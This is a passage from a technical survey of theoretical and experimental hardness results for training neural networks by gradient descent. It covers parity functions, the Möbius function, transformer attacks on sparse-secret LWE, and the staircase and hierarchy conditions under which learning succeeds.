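The argument is similar to the one for the statistical query (SQ) bound on parities. The hidden neurons determine which averages appear in the gradient, so a network with a small effective width makes few independent queries. With too few queries, at least two targets are consistent with every gradient being reported as zero, and the hidden layer never changes.

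For parities of k bits, Q is the number of ways to choose k of the D inputs. With D = 1,000, k = 5 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 800, ignoring constants, although a handful of neurons can compute any one of these parities. Singh and colleagues show that when all the initial weights are nonnegative, the required width is of order D^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors, and they construct a learner that matches this.

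With N fresh examples, τ² is about 1/N, so the product of width and number of examples must be at least of order D^(k−1). A wider network could then learn from fewer examples. But this last step assumes that the hidden layer barely changes while the examples accumulate, and that SGD learns from them only through averages. Singh and colleagues leave open whether SGD is limited in this way or can do better by using individual examples.

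## What happens when networks are trained on functions known to be hard?

The limits on gradient descent are proved under conditions on noise, batch size, loss and starting weights, and ordinary training rarely meets all of them. Researchers have therefore trained networks on hard functions to see what happens. Most of these experiments use parities, but some use a function from number theory or samples from the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

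In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of the d input bits, labelled random inputs with the parity of those bits, and trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons. The network was wide enough to compute any such parity, but its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around 30 bits it did no better than guessing, although Gaussian elimination could find the subset from only about 50 examples. Abbe and Sandon report a similar failure for a ReLU network with three hidden layers.

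### Parities of a few bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tried subsets of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. These are much smaller than random subsets, which usually contain about 15 bits when n = 30. They trained 15 kinds of network, from single neurons with wave-shaped activations to ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, and drew fresh examples at every step. They also varied the loss, the initial weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024).

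With at least one of four step sizes, every combination reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think this was not a random search that eventually got lucky, although it looks like one. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas some random searches would have. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times to learn, even with different examples. Very wide networks, with up to three million neurons, did not learn faster in proportion to their width, which they would have done if each neuron searched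 on its own.

Their explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal from the start. Write the bits as 1 and −1, and take a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. If the loss is minus the label times the output, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of

y · xᵢ · (1 if x₁ + … + xₙ > 0, and 0 otherwise)

If bit i is in the hidden subset, y · xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 bits, because xᵢ² = 1. Otherwise it is a parity of k + 1 bits. The threshold function in the brackets correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the relevant weights move faster. For n = 31 the averages are:

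| k | Relevant weights | Other weights | Examples at which the noise is as small as the relevant average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | −0.0025 | About 100 |
| 4 | −0.0025 | 0.0003 | About 80,000 |

A very large batch would reveal the subset in one step, but SGD with small batches adds up many noisy steps, in which the relevant weights drift steadily while the others wander. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while the loss was flat, and differently when they trained on random labels. The loss fell only after the relevant weights had grown larger than all the others.

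The fall can be sudden even if training has no randomness. Barak and colleagues analyse a network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate group of inputs. Suppose k = 4, each sum covers 100 inputs, only one of which is relevant, and all weights start at 1. With exact gradients and the same loss as before, only the four relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other three. If w is their common value, then dw/dt = w³, so w = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = ½. But the other 99 inputs in each sum add noise of size about 10, which hides the relevant input until w is about as large.

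| Share of the time up to t = ½ | w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 96% | 5 | 49% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 0.5% |

The number of steps grows favourably for smaller n, but Barak and colleagues found that the exponent gets worse as n increases. They suspect this happens because the weights drift too far from their starting values before the signal has built up.

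### Reaching the statistical query limit

SQ algorithms need about n^k queries to learn a parity of k bits, for constant k. Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can learn it with about n^(k+1) examples, which amounts to about n^(k+2) queries because each example supplies one query per weight. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows that sign SGD can learn it with about n^k queries. This method moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates, and ignores gradients below a threshold. With small steps it behaves much like Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers.

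Kou and colleagues use neurons that raise their input to the power k, with initial weights of 1 or −1. Weight decay shrinks all the weights at every step. In about half of the neurons, the starting signs of the relevant weights match the sign of the output weight, and in those neurons the gradient exactly restores what the relevant weights lose. All other weights shrink toward zero. Training takes about n^(k−1) examples, or n^k queries, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

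Their experiments are small:

| Bits | k | Hidden neurons | Batch size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 64 | 99.7% |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 256 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 128 | 2,048 | 96.9% |

The choice of activation builds the value of k into the network before training. Sign SGD also treats each coordinate separately, so Kou and colleagues warn that it may work less well if the data's coordinate system is unknown.

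In both sets of experiments, the networks are given only the final label for each input. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that transformers can learn parity much more easily if they also train on intermediate results.

### The parity of all the bits

Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent from Gaussian weights fails on the parity of all the bits. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, show that gradient descent can succeed if every initial weight is randomly 1 or −1. In their experiment, a ReLU network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 neurons started from such weights, multiplied by a common scale factor, and learned the parity of 50 bits using SGD with batches of 64.

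The reason is that, when the weights w are all ±1, a neuron's input w·x determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. Let m be the number of positions where w and x have opposite signs. Then w·x = d − 2m, and the product of all the inputs equals the product of all the weights times (−1)^m. For example, w = (1, −1, 1, 1) and x = (1, 1, −1, 1) differ in two positions, so w·x = 0, and both products are −1 because (−1)² = 1. With Gaussian weights, w·x doesn't determine m, so this relationship no longer holds.

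Abbe and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of about d⁴ ReLU neurons reaches perfect accuracy after a single gradient step on the output weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà had previously proved only a slight advantage over chance.

Changing the initial weights can undo this success. When Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to them, accuracy fell as the noise grew. With 50 bits, the network still learned something at a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, but with more bits it failed at these levels too. It also failed when they drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or set a fraction of them to zero. Engineers normally draw initial weights from a continuous distribution, so they would not find this solution by accident.

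### Counting prime factors

Unlike parities, which theorists chose because they are hard, the Möbius function μ comes from number theory. If a square larger than 1 divides n, then μ(n) = 0. Otherwise μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Number theorists have long believed that μ behaves much like a sequence of coin tosses.

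Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves that a fully connected network of any depth or width cannot learn the Möbius function μ(n) by noisy gradient descent if its initial weights are Gaussian. The network receives n either as its d digits in a fixed prime base or as its remainders modulo d different primes, with each digit or remainder represented as a point on a circle. If the number of steps, the limit on the gradients and the inverse of the noise are all polynomial in d, the probability that the trained network has a noticeably smaller squared error than always answering 0 shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in d.

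The proof uses the G-alignment of Abbe and Boix-Adserà. Rotating all the points on one circle by the same angle does not affect training. For these rotations, the alignment of μ is its largest squared correlation with any function in a family of waves. In base 2, the points are 1 and −1, a rotation flips a sign, and the waves are the parities of the binary digits. So the theorem requires μ to be almost uncorrelated with every parity, which Ben Green and Jean Bourgain had already proved. Pozdnyakov extends their work to other prime bases. For remainders, Harold Davenport's 1937 theorem is enough. The result needs no cryptographic assumption, and it applies to one particular function rather than the worst function in a class.

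Pozdnyakov compares the theorem with experiments by David Lowry-Duda, who trained transformers to predict μ(n) from remainders. The transformers could predict with some success whether μ(n) is zero, but they struggled to beat guessing on μ(n) itself. The remainders partly reveal whether μ(n) is zero, because about 81% of odd numbers have no square factor, compared with 41% of even numbers.

The theorem does not cover transformers that learn their own encoding of the digits, though Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too. Failure on μ is harder to interpret than failure on parity. A small network can compute any parity, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute μ(n) for large n without factoring n. Training may therefore fail on μ because no network of reasonable size can compute it.

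### Transformers against lattice cryptography

Several hardness theorems rest on LWE, so a network that could learn LWE in general would undermine them. *SALSA* (Wenger, 2022) trained transformers to predict b from a in LWE samples b = a·s + e mod q. The secrets s were binary (every entry was 0 or 1) and sparse (few entries were 1). Such secrets speed up homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

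The attacker can recover the secret once the transformer predicts b better than chance, even if its predictions aren't accurate. To find the bit sᵢ, the attacker adds q/2 to the entry aᵢ and measures the average change in the prediction over many inputs. The prediction should stay about the same if sᵢ is 0 and move by q/2 if sᵢ is 1. These are membership queries, which an eavesdropper can't make to Alice but can make to the network because it has partly learned her secret.

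SALSA worked only for n up to 128 and secrets with three or four 1s, and it needed millions of samples. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) handled much larger n and secrets with many more 1s by first running a lattice-reduction algorithm called BKZ on the samples. BKZ combines the equations so that most entries of a become small, although the errors grow. Because the attacker can combine the same samples in many different ways, the attack needs only about 4n intercepted samples.

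BKZ leaves some entries of a at full size, and transformers learn poorly when several of these are in the same positions as 1s in the secret, because a·s then wraps around the modulus many times. Earlier attacks failed with more than three such 1s. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to eight, mainly by training on more examples and repeating them. They then found the remaining bits with a form of linear regression.

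| Attack | n | Modulus q | Most 1s in a recovered binary secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 350 | 2³² | 60 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 2⁴¹ | 63 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256 | 2¹² | 14 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256 | 2²⁰ | 70 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 512 | 2²⁸ | 12 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 512 | 2⁴¹ | 75 |

The attack works much better with a large modulus because BKZ can then shrink more of the entries. The maximum number of 1s in a recovered secret overstates how well the attack usually works, since some secrets happen to have few 1s in the difficult positions. For n = 256 and q = 2²⁰, Alfarano and colleagues estimate that the attack can recover 98% of secrets with 33 ones but only 38% of those with 70. Secrets that also contain −1s gave similar results.

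Each transformer had only four layers and trained for about five days on one GPU. Preparing the data took far more computation, about 42 million CPU hours of lattice reduction. Larger transformers did no better, but repeating examples helped a great deal.

It is doubtful that transformers beat standard attacks. Alfarano and colleagues say that transformers outperform methods without machine learning at comparable budgets, but their table includes only one such method, Cool and Cruel, which tries all possibilities for the difficult bits of the secret. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* had found that Cool and Cruel outperformed established attacks in practice. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and new benchmarks for sparse LWE*, showing that a well-tuned version of the standard primal attack, which looks for the secret as an unusually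 short lattice vector, does better than Cool and Cruel. In a talk on the same work, *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, Kirshanova more cautiously describes the primal attack as about as fast as Cool and Cruel but able to work with fewer samples.

### Do these successes contradict the theorems?

The sparse parities can be learned because there are few of them. Thirty bits have only 27,405 subsets of four, so a computer could test them all on a few dozen examples in well under a second. SGD took up to 100,000 steps, which is consistent with the SQ bound.

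Networks learn the parity of all the bits only when their starting weights almost encode the answer. The theorems that rule out learning this function assume either Gaussian starting weights or enough noise to hide the pattern.

The cleanest comparison for LWE comes from a test by Alfarano and colleagues that skipped lattice reduction. They used n = 64 and q = 2²⁰, and counted a setting as a success if they recovered at least one of three secrets. The last column gives the number of examples in the smallest successful training run on noisy samples, counting an example each time it was used.

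| 1s in the secret | Possible secrets | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41,664 | 1 million |
| 4 | 635,376 | 16 million |
| 5 | 7.6 million | 400 million |
| 6 | 75 million | 1 billion |

In every row, the transformer processed more examples than there were possible secrets, so training on unreduced samples had no advantage over trying every secret in turn.

With lattice reduction, the transformer does narrow the search. For n = 256 and q = 2²⁰, BKZ leaves 34 entries at full size, and there are about 18 million ways to place eight 1s among them. The attack makes only 15,000 guesses after each round of training. But BKZ, like Gaussian elimination, combines individual equations, so SQ bounds don't apply to the attack as a whole.

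The cryptographic theorems apply to such combined attacks, but they assume that the secret's entries are uniformly random modulo q. For n = 256 and q = 2¹², there are 2^3,072 such secrets, compared with about 10²² binary secrets with fourteen 1s. None of these attacks has recovered a uniformly random secret.

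## Which explanations of gradient descent's success do the hardness results rule out?

Neural networks trained by gradient descent can recognise photographs and continue sentences. The same kinds of network, trained in the same way on the parity of a random subset of a few dozen bits, do no better than guessing, although they have enough neurons to compute the answer. Since the architecture and the algorithm are the same, the difference must come from the targets or the data.

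Furman and colleagues turn this into a test for explanations. Suppose someone argues that gradient descent will succeed on images, but the argument uses no property of images. The same argument also applies to parity, which gradient descent fails to learn, so it must be wrong or incomplete. Pseudorandom functions give a stricter test, because every efficient algorithm fails on them. An explanation that fails the test may still describe something that training needs, but it can't be the full reason for success.

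### Extra width

Engineers have long found that larger networks are easier to train. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) demonstrated this in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*. They passed random 150-dimensional inputs through a random ReLU network with 60 hidden neurons, then trained new networks on the resulting input-output pairs. SGD converged much faster when the new network had two, four or eight times as many hidden neurons as the original.

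They also explain why extremely wide networks are easy to fit. Suppose we have m training examples and a hidden layer of m neurons with fixed random weights. Each neuron produces a list of m outputs, one per example, and these lists are almost always linearly independent. So for any m labels, some linear combination of the lists matches them exactly, and we can find it by solving linear equations.

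This argument fails the test because it works for any labels. With 1,000 neurons we can fit 1,000 examples of a 60-bit parity, but we could fit 1,000 labels chosen by coin toss equally well. On new inputs, the fitted network would almost certainly do no better than guessing. Livni and colleagues acknowledge that such large networks will overfit.

A more moderate increase in width doesn't avoid the hardness either. The cryptographic theorems cover improper learners, which can output a much larger network than the target. If no efficient improper learner exists for targets with n neurons, then training a network with any polynomial number of neurons must fail on some of those targets. So the speed-up in the experiment must depend on its targets. Their sixty random weight vectors in 150 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, and efficient algorithms exist for many networks with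 linearly independent weight vectors when the inputs are Gaussian.

Width does have some effect on hard targets. In the sparse-parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, wide networks had fewer unusually slow runs. Width can also make up for imprecise gradients, and the learner that Singh and colleagues construct shows how. Each of its neurons adds up a pool of s of the D inputs. If a pool contains all but one of the k bits in the hidden subset, the gradient reveals the missing one. Smaller pools give a stronger signal, but the network then needs more of them to cover every possible subset. For D = 1,000 and k = 3, ignoring constants:

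| Pool size | Strength of the signal | Neurons | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 | 28 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 690 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 69,000 | 100 |

The product of the last two columns stays at about seven million, which is roughly D^(k−1) log D. For a parity of half the bits, this product is exponential in D, so no practical width is enough.

### Fixed features and infinite width

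Other theories replace the network with something simpler. A kernel method starts from a fixed list of features, which are functions of the input, and learns only how to weight them. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent provably approaches the minimum. The link to neural networks is the tangent kernel. If the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀)·∇f(x; w₀)

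The gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at w₀, depends only on the input x, so its coordinates act as fixed features. In some infinite-width limits, the weights move so little that the linear approximation around w₀ holds throughout training.

On average, N fixed features capture at most a fraction N/2ⁿ of a parity on n bits. The 2ⁿ parities are perpendicular unit vectors, and the linear combinations of N features form a space of at most N dimensions. If we project every parity onto this space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most N, so their average is at most N/2ⁿ. For 60 bits, a billion features capture at most about a billionth of a parity on average. Capturing every parity would take about 2ⁿ features.

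Furman and colleagues make a more general argument. A kernel predictor is a sum with one term for each training example,

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₘk(x, xₘ)

so evaluating it takes about as many resources as learning it. The hard functions in this report are quick to compute but slow to learn, and no kernel predictor can be both. Some infinite-width limits have no formula for the kernel at all, so nobody can evaluate them exactly. Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, are another popular simplification, but they compute only linear functions and so contain no hard targets.

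The kernel explanation thus correctly predicts failure on parity, but it also predicts failures that don't happen. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* gives a family of parity problems that gradient descent on a network learns, but that no fixed list of features can fit unless the list or its weights are exponentially large. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* finds a similar gap between fixed features and trained networks. The networks still have to search for the relevant bits, however, and on uniformly random bits they need about d^k examples to learn a parity of k out of d bits.

 

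The parity problems in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) and those with non-uniform inputs in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) have input distributions that help the network find the hidden bits. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Most of its inputs are uniformly random bits, written as 1 and −1, but in a small fraction of inputs each bit is 1 with probability 75%. The label y is the parity of k hidden bits. On the biased inputs, the average of y·xᵢ is (½)^(k−1) if bit i is hidden and (½)^(k+1) if it is not. For k = 4, these are 1/8 and 1/32, so gradient descent can pick out the hidden bits. The network is specially designed to then output the parity of those bits, and its error falls to zero. A kernel of reasonable size can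 also use the bias, but it gains almost nothing on the uniform inputs, which make up most of the data.

Malach and colleagues also show that when a network's initial output is 0, training can succeed only if the tangent kernel has at least a slight advantage over a constant predictor. With this start, the first gradient of the squared loss consists of the correlations between the label and the tangent features. If these are all smaller than the error in the gradient, the estimated gradient may be zero, in which case training never starts. If any is larger, the kernel can already predict slightly better than a constant. We can infer little from this advantage about how accurate the trained network will become. The result does not extend to nonzero initial outputs, because Malach and colleagues construct a network that learns from such a start even though no kernel of reasonable size has a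 noticeable advantage.

### A loss surface without traps

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss or leaves it the same. The time SGD takes to escape can grow exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier relative to the noise. A popular explanation of deep learning's success is that large networks have no bad local minima. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015), for example, proves that the loss surface gains favourable properties as the network grows beyond the size it needs.

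Furman and colleagues tested this explanation on tree tensor networks, which can compute parity but are simple enough to analyse. Each node in the tree combines the vectors it receives and passes the result to its parent. A node's output is linear in each input vector when the others stay fixed, but the node can multiply entries from different inputs. If every node has only one input, the tree is a chain and the network is a deep linear network.

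To compute with bits, we write 0 as the vector (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1). A node that receives (p₀, p₁) and (q₀, q₁) can then compute their XOR as

(p₀q₀ + p₁q₁, p₀q₁ + p₁q₀)

For the bits 1 and 0, this gives (0, 1), which is 1. A balanced tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits, and letting some nodes ignore inputs gives the parity of any subset. These networks are quick to evaluate, but no efficient SQ algorithm can learn them because they include every parity function.

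Furman and colleagues prove that these networks nevertheless have no bad local minima. The main condition is that the minimum be what they call minimum-norm, meaning that no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squared weights. Multiplying one node's weights by 10 and dividing its parent's by 10, for example, leaves the function unchanged but usually increases this sum. If some setting of the weights computes the target exactly, then every minimum-norm local minimum of the average squared error has zero loss. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

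The condition is fairly natural, because gradient descent with infinitely small steps stays at minimum-norm points if it starts at one, and a penalty on large weights pulls training towards them. Without the condition, bad local minima can exist, and Furman and colleagues construct one. Even then, from any imperfect setting of the weights there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises, though it may cross a long flat stretch first.

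The theorem holds for parity as much as for any other target, so the absence of bad local minima can't explain why gradient descent succeeds on real tasks. What makes parity slow instead may be a very flat saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction leads downhill. Suppose every weight in the parity tree is ½. Each node then outputs (½, ½), so the network gives both answers equal weight whatever the input. Now take four bits and three nodes, and move each node a little towards XOR by changing its weights to ½ + s and ½ − s. The output for the correct answer becomes

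½ + 4s³

With s = 0.1, that is 0.504. If only two of the three nodes change, the output stays at exactly ½, because each node helps only if the others change too. With 64 bits and 63 nodes, making the same change to every node improves the output by about 5 × 10^(−45).

Furman and colleagues prove that moving a small distance r from this point, in any direction, lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). In their terms, the point is a saddle of order at least n/2. They conjecture that the true order is n − 2, as in the example, and have checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

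To see how this slows training, suppose that the loss falls as s^k along the best direction. Gradient descent then moves at speed ks^(k−1), which is tiny when s is small. At an ordinary saddle, where k = 2, getting from s = 0.1 to s = 1 takes about 1.2 units of time. With k = n/2 + 1, it takes far longer:

| Bits | k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 67 |
| 16 | 9 | 160,000 |
| 32 | 17 | 4 × 10^12 |

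This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't prove that training is slow, because gradient descent might never come near this saddle, and noise could change how long it takes to leave. It does show how descending a loss surface can take exponential time even without traps. To explain success on real tasks, a theory of loss surfaces would have to show that the saddles in those tasks are less flat.

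### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Unlike the explanations so far, the manifold hypothesis is about the data. It holds that real inputs lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A photograph may have a million pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) asked which properties of such a surface make neural networks learnable.

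Low dimension and limited curvature are not enough. Kiani and colleagues measure smoothness by the reach, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A surface with a large reach bends gently and never comes close to itself. They construct a one-dimensional curve that winds through the n-dimensional unit cube, passing near its corners in the order of a Gray code, a list of all bit strings in which neighbours differ in one bit:

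000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

The curve rounds off each turn with a quarter circle, so each point on it has at most two coordinates strictly between 0 and 1. A Gray code mostly changes its last bits, so the first half of a random point's coordinates are almost always all exactly 0 or 1. With 100 coordinates, the chance of an exception is less than one in a hundred trillion. These first coordinates are almost uniformly random bits, so a parity of a hidden subset of them is about as hard to learn as before.

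For a larger reach R, the construction repeats each bit about 4R² times. With R = 5 and 10,000 inputs, this leaves 100 different bits. If R grows more slowly than some power of n with an exponent below 1/2, SQ algorithms need a number of queries exponential in a power of n to learn one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on the curve. If local generators exist, no other efficient algorithm can learn these networks either.

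Learning on the curve is hard because the curve is extremely long. With 100 bits its length is about 10^30, even though it fits inside a cube with sides of length 1. If a surface has constant dimension and at most polynomial volume (length, for a curve), then under mild conditions on the distribution, a polynomial number of examples covers nearly all of it. The output of a constant-depth network with polynomial weights can't change much over a very short distance, so a learner can copy the label of the nearest example. Kiani and colleagues also prove that the volume is polynomial whenever the surface's reach grows faster than √n.

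Their experiments are consistent with this. On a ten-dimensional sphere, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned from only 1,000 examples, even though its targets came from a class that is hard for CSQ learners on Gaussian inputs. On the winding curve, networks learned parities only when n was small, and adding hidden layers did not help.

A bound on volume therefore passes the test, since it excludes the surfaces on which parity is hard, but it may not describe real data. Kiani and colleagues estimate that the 784-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST lie on surfaces with between 66 dimensions (for ones) and 120 (for twos). Dividing a 66-dimensional unit cube into cells half a unit wide gives about 7 × 10^19 cells, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images. Copying the nearest label works fairly well on MNIST, but this guarantee does not explain why. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data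 lie between their two regimes, with a dimension that varies from place to place, and leave open whether such data are provably learnable.

### Are the hard targets simply unrealistic?

A common reply to the hardness results is that worst-case theorems are correct but irrelevant to practice, because nobody needs to learn a parity of 30 random bits or decrypt messages with a neural network. People who hold this view think theorists should study typical problems instead.

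A class can be hard to learn even if its typical members are easy, but some of the hardness results cover more than rare worst cases. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* shows that, in its setting, gradient descent fails on every parity of enough bits. Other theorems cover networks with random or slightly perturbed weights. Abbe and Sandon also cite evidence from Shamir that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets alone guarantee that gradient methods succeed.

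Even if real tasks are all easy, the reply is incomplete without an explanation of what makes them easy. A short description can't be enough, because some hard targets have one too. Any parity on 60 bits can be specified with 60 bits, and a pseudorandom function with just its key. That explanation has to identify a property of targets and inputs together that real tasks have and parities of many bits lack. Researchers would have to be able to check for this property in real data and prove that gradient descent learns efficiently whenever it holds.

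## What do real tasks offer that the hard ones lack?

Suppose the label is the parity of 15 hidden bits and a learner has found 14 of them. On uniformly random inputs it still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. In most real tasks, partial knowledge seems to help. Someone who can recognise wheels but not doors will still pick out cars in photographs more often than chance would. Theorists have made this difference precise through conditions on the target, on the inputs, or on what the training examples contain besides the final answer.

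### Partial credit

With bits written as 1 and −1, the parity of the first three bits is the product x₁x₂x₃. Compare it with

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both targets depend on the same three of n uniformly random bits, and the learner has to find out which three. It can average the label times products of bits:

| Average, for each bit i not yet found | y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | y = x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
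| y·xᵢ | 1 for i = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 for every i |
| y·x₁·xᵢ | 1 for i = 2, otherwise 0 | 0 for every i |
| y·x₁x₂·xᵢ | 1 for i = 3, otherwise 0 | 1 for i = 3, otherwise 0 |

If n = 1,000, the learner can find the bits in the sum one at a time by computing about 3,000 averages. With the product alone, it can't detect the third bit until it has guessed the other two, and there are 166 million possible triples.

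SGD can find the bits of the sum in the same order. The label correlates with x₁, so the weights on x₁ grow first. A ReLU neuron with a large positive weight on x₁ is on when x₁ = 1 and off when x₁ = −1, so its slope is roughly (1 + x₁)/2. The gradient for weight i then contains the average of y·x₁·xᵢ, so the weight on x₂ starts to grow.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, define a general class of such targets. A function has the staircase property if it is a sum of parities in which every parity on two or more bits is accompanied by a parity on all but one of those bits. The nonzero coefficients must be neither too small nor too large. If the sum has polynomially many terms, a deep network trained one neuron at a time by a gradient method can learn the function in polynomial time. The network's connections are random, so unlike the networks of Abbe and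 Sandon, it does not contain a ready-made learning program.

Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer ReLU network on 30-bit inputs, with the staircase that runs from x₁ up to x₁x₂…x₁₀ as the target. The error fell almost to zero. The same network with the same settings learned nothing when the target was x₁x₂…x₁₀ alone, even though it had learned this parity as part of the staircase, after the smaller ones.

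Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, allow for steps of different heights. Put the parities in a target's sum in some order, and count how many new bits each one adds to those before it. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes it smallest. For targets that depend on a constant number of d inputs, they conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about d^(L−1) steps if the leap L is at least 2, and about d steps if it is 1. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

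| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 4 | 1 billion | 10^15 |

Because a kernel method has fixed features, it cannot use the lower steps to reach the higher ones, and the resources it needs depend only on the largest parity.

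The conjecture excludes a few degenerate targets. So far it has been proved only for certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs, with the network trained one layer at a time and extra limits on the weights. When the inputs are bits, Abbe and colleagues prove that CSQ algorithms need about d^L queries. They also trained a network on 100-bit inputs with the target x₁ + x₁…x₅ + x₁…x₉ + x₁…x₁₄. It learned the four parities in order, and the error plateaued before each new one.

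A lone parity is unusual among functions of a few bits. A function whose values are random real numbers almost surely has some correlation with every parity, so its leap is 1. The majority of three bits equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which also has leap 1. But the correlations have to be large enough to detect. A random function of 30 bits that takes the values 1 and −1 typically has a correlation of only about 1/30,000 with any given parity, and detecting that takes around a billion examples.

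A small leap is also not enough when many bits matter. Take the sum of 30 hidden bits plus the parity of 15 of them. The single bits introduce all 30 variables, so the leap is 1. Once the network has found those variables, it still has to find the right parity among 155 million candidates. The target does not have the staircase property, because it contains no parity of 14 bits. Abbe and colleagues warn of this problem with a similar example.

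### Parts that correlate with the whole

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed a related condition, local correlation, for targets that a circuit or deep network computes in stages. It requires the intermediate results to correlate with the final label. Consider the circuit

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

with uniformly random bits. The output is 1 with probability 62.5% if x₁ is 1, and 25% if x₁ is 0. If the first AND gate outputs 1, the final output is certain to be 1, and otherwise the probability is again 25%. A network can therefore learn something about the lowest gates from the final label alone, and then use their outputs to learn the next layer. If we replace every gate with XOR, all these probabilities become 50%, and training the first layer on the label achieves nothing.

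Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that layer-by-layer gradient descent can learn circuits of logarithmic depth under such a condition. But Abbe and colleagues point out that the network's architecture has to match the circuit, which an engineer would not normally know.

Both conditions are versions of the old idea that deep networks succeed because real data are hierarchical. Random hierarchy models are a simple mathematical form of this idea. The label is a symbol, and a randomly chosen rule replaces it with a string of s symbols. Further rules replace each of those symbols with its own string of s symbols, and so on for L levels. The learner sees only the label and the final string.

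*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an L-layer convolutional network can learn such a model from about m^L examples if each symbol has m rules. Shallow networks are conjectured to need about m^(s^L). With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 4, and ignoring constants, the convolutional network needs 256 examples and a shallow network would need about 4 billion.

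The proof relies on synonyms, strings that come from the same symbol. Since the label affects a string only through that symbol, synonyms have the same statistical relation to the label. Each layer can use this to group them, which leaves the next layer with a shorter input. This works only if the strings correlate with the label, as in local correlation. Ren and colleagues also assume that the learner knows s, so that its layers line up with the levels of the data.

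### Helpful inputs

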